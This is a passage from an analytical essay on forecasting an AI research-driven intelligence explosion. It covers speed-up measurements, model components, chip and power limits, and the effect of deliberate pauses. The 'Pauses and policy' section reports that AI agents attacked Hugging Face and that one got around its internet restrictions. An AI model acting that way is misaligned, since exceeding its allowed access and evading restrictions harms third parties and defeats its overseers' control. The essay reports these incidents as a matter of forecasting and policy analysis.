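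But two points can't determine the shape of a curve. A straight line from 1% to 26% reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve through the same points passes 90% in February 2027. Neither projection measures how much faster research would go. If Claude led 90% of the work but the other 10% took as long as before, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to a factor of ten.

OpenAI publishes more about how its systems perform on individual tasks. In *Research acceleration*, it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which, under human direction, can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The success rates discussed earlier come from the same programme, but they count completed tasks, which may still have taken up a researcher's time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026)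 reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An estimate of the speed-up would have to subtract the time spent on these interventions and on failed attempts.

McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing, including where the company stands against its threshold. That analysis could answer some of the questions about the baseline, but it would not independently check METR's result, because both organisations worked from the same records.

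## What a model of the route has to contain

Even an exact measurement of the speed-up at Anthropic would cover only one company over one year. Forecasting from it requires working out what happens as AI takes over more of the research, chips run short, or the people in charge become alarmed. Sandberg argues that models are useful because they force people to state their assumptions, and that the predictions may matter less than how they vary with those assumptions. The forecasts described so far suggest that a model of the route to a singularity needs ten things.

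### Ten components

- A testable endpoint. If the forecaster doesn't say what would count as the event, nobody can score the forecast.
- Growth of inputs such as staff, money and computing power. A model that leaves these out credits all past progress to cleverness.
- A law of research progress, which relates effort to results. A bare trend line can't tell us whether progress speeds up or fades when AI takes over.
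- A schedule of partial automation. Otherwise AI contributes nothing until the day it does everything. METR found a similar gap in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.
- Substitution between labour and computation. Without it, a million AI researchers sharing the same chips do a million times the work.
- Cycle times. A model without them can produce a new generation of AI every few days when training one takes months.
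- Ceilings. Without one, the curve continues past anything physically possible.
- Supply of chips and power. A model can otherwise spend money on hardware that nobody is able to make or plug in.
- Deliberate slowdowns. Leaving them out amounts to assuming that no company or government ever reacts to what AI does.
- Uncertainty about the model's own form. Without it, the margin of error covers the numbers in the equation but not the equation, which is how Roodman's model got odds of 10⁶⁹ to 1 in favour of an explosion.

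In the table, M marks a measured value, E an estimated value, and J a value that is judged or assumed for illustration. A dash means that the main calculation leaves the component out or holds it fixed.

| Component | Roodman | Davidson, base rates | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Cotra, anchors | Davidson, takeoff | Chan and colleagues | Ord | Li and colleagues | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
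| Testable endpoint | – | J | J | J | J | J | – | – | J |
| Growth of inputs | E | M, J | J | M, J | M, J | – | – | – | M, J |
| Law of progress | E | – | – | – | E | E | J | E | J |
| Partial automation | – | – | – | – | J | – | – | – | J |
| Labour and computation | – | – | – | – | J | – | – | – | J |
| Cycle times | – | – | – | – | – | – | J | J | – |
| Ceilings | – | – | – | J | J | – | J | – | – |
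| Chips and power | – | – | J | – | J | – | – | – | – |
| Deliberate slowdowns | – | – | J | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Uncertainty about form | – | J | – | J | J | – | – | – | – |

The table omits surveys because respondents may have considered all ten components or none. It also omits METR's assessment of Anthropic because the assessment measures a speed-up and doesn't model what follows.

Davidson's takeoff model comes closest to a full set, but most of its entries are judgements. Measured values appear only in the row for inputs. Only Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put a number on deliberate slowdowns, but their calculation has no law of progress, so a slowdown can affect whether AI meets the 2043 deadline but not the course of an explosion.

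A model can also include a component in too simple a form. Most of the models with a law of progress use a single number for returns to research. Tadepalli separates the returns from making AI cheaper to run from the returns from making it more capable, and shows that an explosion requires both to be above 1. If the first is 1.6 and the second is 0.9, progress fades, although a model that used their average would predict acceleration.

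Of the components now estimated by judgment, partial automation is the one companies could most easily measure. At present, modellers often rely on what staff report. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent put the rise in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, and the rise in speed at 3 times. Using the speed figure in a model that requires the value figure would roughly double the input.

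Cunningham and colleagues describe a way to estimate how much AI contributes to a company's research without asking for opinions. If the company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI indicates that contribution. They infer from older studies that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth roughly 15% to 30% more AI workers. For the loop to sustain itself, each point has to raise total research effort by about 15%, so running AI would have to take between half and all of the research budget. The estimate of 15% to 30% is shaky because it combines two studies that used different tasks and models. The companies know the budget share exactly but don't publish it.

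### Chips, memory and power

Chip supply matters even to a software explosion, because researchers need chips to run experiments and AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Part of that growth comes from spending. *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (Fortune, August 2026) reports that quarterly revenue at the largest maker of AI chips rose 106% in a year. If spending doubles each year, computation per dollar has to grow about 1.6-fold a year to account for the rest.

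Spending can't double every year for long. The four largest American technology companies planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026. At that rate, their investment would reach $5.8 trillion in 2029 and $11.6 trillion in 2030, nearly a tenth of what the world now produces in a year. Once spending growth slowed, growth in computing power would have to slow towards the rate at which computation gets cheaper.

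Money is also only one of the things a data centre needs. In a model, the computing capacity that companies can add each year is

new capacity = the least of (what they can pay for, processors made, memory made, power connected)

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it. If chipmakers double their output of processors in a year but memory output rises by only half, the industry gets only 50% more working chips, however much it is willing to pay. A model that extrapolates spending alone would predict a doubling.

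Power takes longer to expand than most of the other inputs. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch AI puts Colossus 2, the largest data center operating in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. If the site's computing power were to multiply by 3.3 each year while computation per watt multiplied by 1.4, the site would need about 2.4 times as much electricity each year. After two years it would use more than 5,000 megawatts, the output of about five large nuclear reactors. Companies can spread the work over several sites, which makes it easier to find the power but harder to train one model on all the chips.

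Local opposition adds to these limits. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. That averages $28 billion a year, about 4% of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. The effect is small so far, though it could grow.

How much a shortage would slow AI depends on whether better algorithms need more computation to be useful. The usual assumption is that capability depends on A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training computation. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme alternative:

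C = min(A, T) × T

In the alternative formula, better algorithms help only as far as there is enough computation to exploit them. Suppose A and T both start at 1, AI researchers improve algorithms a thousandfold, and computation triples. The usual formula gives a 3,000-fold gain, while the alternative gives 3 × 3, or ninefold. The true gain is probably somewhere in between, but nearly all the software estimates described earlier use the usual formula.

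Supply can also strengthen the loop, because better AI earns money that buys more chips. The same paper calculates that acceleration sustains itself only if the combined strength of the research loop and the economic loops exceeds 1. It roughly estimates the research loop at 0.6. If extra money bought only training computation, the economic loop could supply the other 0.4 as long as each index point raised a company's budget by about 7%. This loop would be slow because factories and power stations take time to build. The 7% is hard to check because AI companies get most of their money from investors who are betting on future models. Elsewhere in the economy, nine out of ten executives in a survey of more than 5,000 reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

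### Pauses and policy

Companies slowed their own work several times in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September, OpenAI stopped most training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

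A company that shelves a public release can still use the system for its own research, so in a model the loop would keep running and lose only the product's income. Halting training and tool use would stop the loop.

In Chan and colleagues' example, software improves a thousandfold in about 18 months once AI does all the research. The example is convenient for comparing rules for slowing down.

| Rule | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
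|---|---|
| No pauses | 18 months |
| Two weeks off after every 13 weeks of work | 20 months |
| A one-in-four chance of a two-month pause at each doubling | 23 months on average |
| No doubling in less than three months | 32 months |

Regular pauses only delay the date at which the equation reaches infinity. The third rule is closer to what happened in 2026, when companies paused because of what their systems did. Under this rule, pauses become more frequent as doublings speed up, so each doubling takes at least half a month on average, even when the research itself takes a day. That removes the finite-time singularity, as does the speed limit in the last row. Ord lists speed limits and forced pauses at chosen levels of capability among the ways to restrict recursive self-improvement.

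A model also has to include more than one company. If the leader pauses for six months and a rival four months behind continues at the same pace, the most advanced AI in the world is delayed by only four months. Anthropic reasoned similarly in February when it dropped its promise to pause. According to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

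Coordination would change that calculation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, September 2026), and President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to check that companies and countries keep such agreements, and to work with data centre operators on how to pause particular research jobs. They also warn that a government could misuse these powers to slow every company except a favoured one, which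 in a model would widen the leader's lead without delaying the leader.

Nobody has a good way to estimate how likely a deliberate slowdown is. Two or three pauses in one summer are too few to estimate a rate from, and the next decision may depend on an election or a single accident. Forecasters can instead publish two results, one that assumes no deliberate slowdown and one that assumes a stated rule. The AI Futures Project already publishes the first. The second would be more useful to a government deciding whether to act, because it would show how much time each rule would add.

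### Early attempts to combine the parts

Some of these components appeared in models decades ago. Sandberg describes a 1979 model in which the political scientist Rein Taagepera linked population, technology and exhaustible resources. Population in this model levels off and may decline, keeps growing hyperbolically for a while, or grows as a double exponential, depending on which limit comes first. Kay Hamacher complained that the singularity models of Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil ignored competition, coordination and the allocation of resources. Sandberg found a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could happen.

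The Uncertain Future, a web application that the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence built mainly in the summer of 2008, was an early attempt to combine the parts into one forecast. The user draws a probability distribution for each of several questions, including how long Moore's law will continue, how much computation it takes to model a brain, and how likely a nuclear war or other great disruption is (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009, *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*). The program combines the answers in a Bayes net, a network of uncertain quantities with arrows from causes to effects, and produces a probability distribution for the date of human-level AI.

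Separating the questions lets a user who knows nothing about nuclear risk borrow an expert's figure for it and think harder about the other questions. It also lets two people who disagree about the date see which of their answers causes the disagreement. Rayhawk and colleagues add that many users find the future they had in mind gets less than half of the probability, because it depends on several uncertain assumptions at once.

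But the designers had fixed the network's structure, and every number in it came from someone's judgment. The network was meant mostly as a demonstration, and a better version would have estimated some of the numbers from past data. It also ended with human-level AI, so it left out the feedback loop that matters most to a singularity.

Epoch AI's review of forecasts from 2022 averaged the results of whole models rather than combining their parts. On average, eight staff members gave a weight of 50% to Cotra's anchors, 28% to Davidson's base rates, 16% to a model based on Hanson's growth modes, and 3% each to a model that counts research insights and a model of copying a human brain in software.

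The weight that staff gave Cotra's model ranged from 14% to 83%. The chance of transformative AI by 2050 comes out at about 16% with the weights of the person who gave it 14%, and about 41% with those of the person who gave it 83%, although both used the same five models. Epoch AI warned that the combined dates were sensitive to the weights and even more so to the method of averaging. If all five models leave out a factor, such as deliberate slowdowns, their average leaves it out too.

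It is still a reasonable way to handle uncertainty about a model's form, and data can replace some of the trust. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to each of four measures of AI capability and tests how well each curve predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the four show strong evidence of acceleration, apparently driven by reasoning models. A forecaster could give more weight to the curves that predict best.

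That would help less with the distant future, where the curves differ most. Ord shows that if A grows at the rate f(A), the time it takes to reach infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from today's A upwards

The integral is finite for f(A) = A^1.39 but not for f(A) = A·log A, which gives a double exponential like Moravec's. Either function can fit a short record, so a sensible model would run both and report both results.

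### One combined estimate

A forecaster without a full model can still combine three clearly defined probabilities. The first is the chance that by the end of 2030 AI can do all of a leading company's AI research at no more than the cost of its staff. The second is the chance that software progress then keeps speeding up without growth in computing power. The third is the chance that progress reaches ten times its 2025 pace before a shortage, a ceiling or a deliberate slowdown stops it. The inputs below are illustrative.

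| | Sceptical inputs | Confident inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AI research is automated by 2030 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Progress then accelerates | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| No limit stops it early | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **All three happen** | **6%** | **45%** |
| Not automated by 2030 | 70% | 20% |
| Automated, but no sustained acceleration | 18% | 24% |
| Accelerates, then stops early | 6% | 11% |

Each probability is conditional on the events above it. The third should therefore apply to a world in which AI already does all the research and is getting faster. Companies in that world probably have plenty of chips, which raises the probability, but governments are probably more alarmed than they are now, which lowers it.

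The two products differ by a factor of 7.5, and the first line accounts for about half of that on a logarithmic scale. Evidence is also arriving fastest on that line. Published figures fall between the two columns. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, and Davidson and colleagues gave about 50% for acceleration from software alone. Multiplying these gives 30%, and a third factor between 0.5 and 0.8 lowers the result to between 15% and 24%. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. These estimates are for different events, and all of them are judgements.

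A pause can affect the estimate in two places. If it delays the work by a year, the chance of automation by 2030 falls to what the chance by 2029 would have been. If that lowers the first of the confident inputs from 0.8 to 0.7, the result falls from 45% to 39%. A halt after the acceleration has begun should be counted in the third factor. A forecaster who counts the same pause in both places will get a result that is too low.
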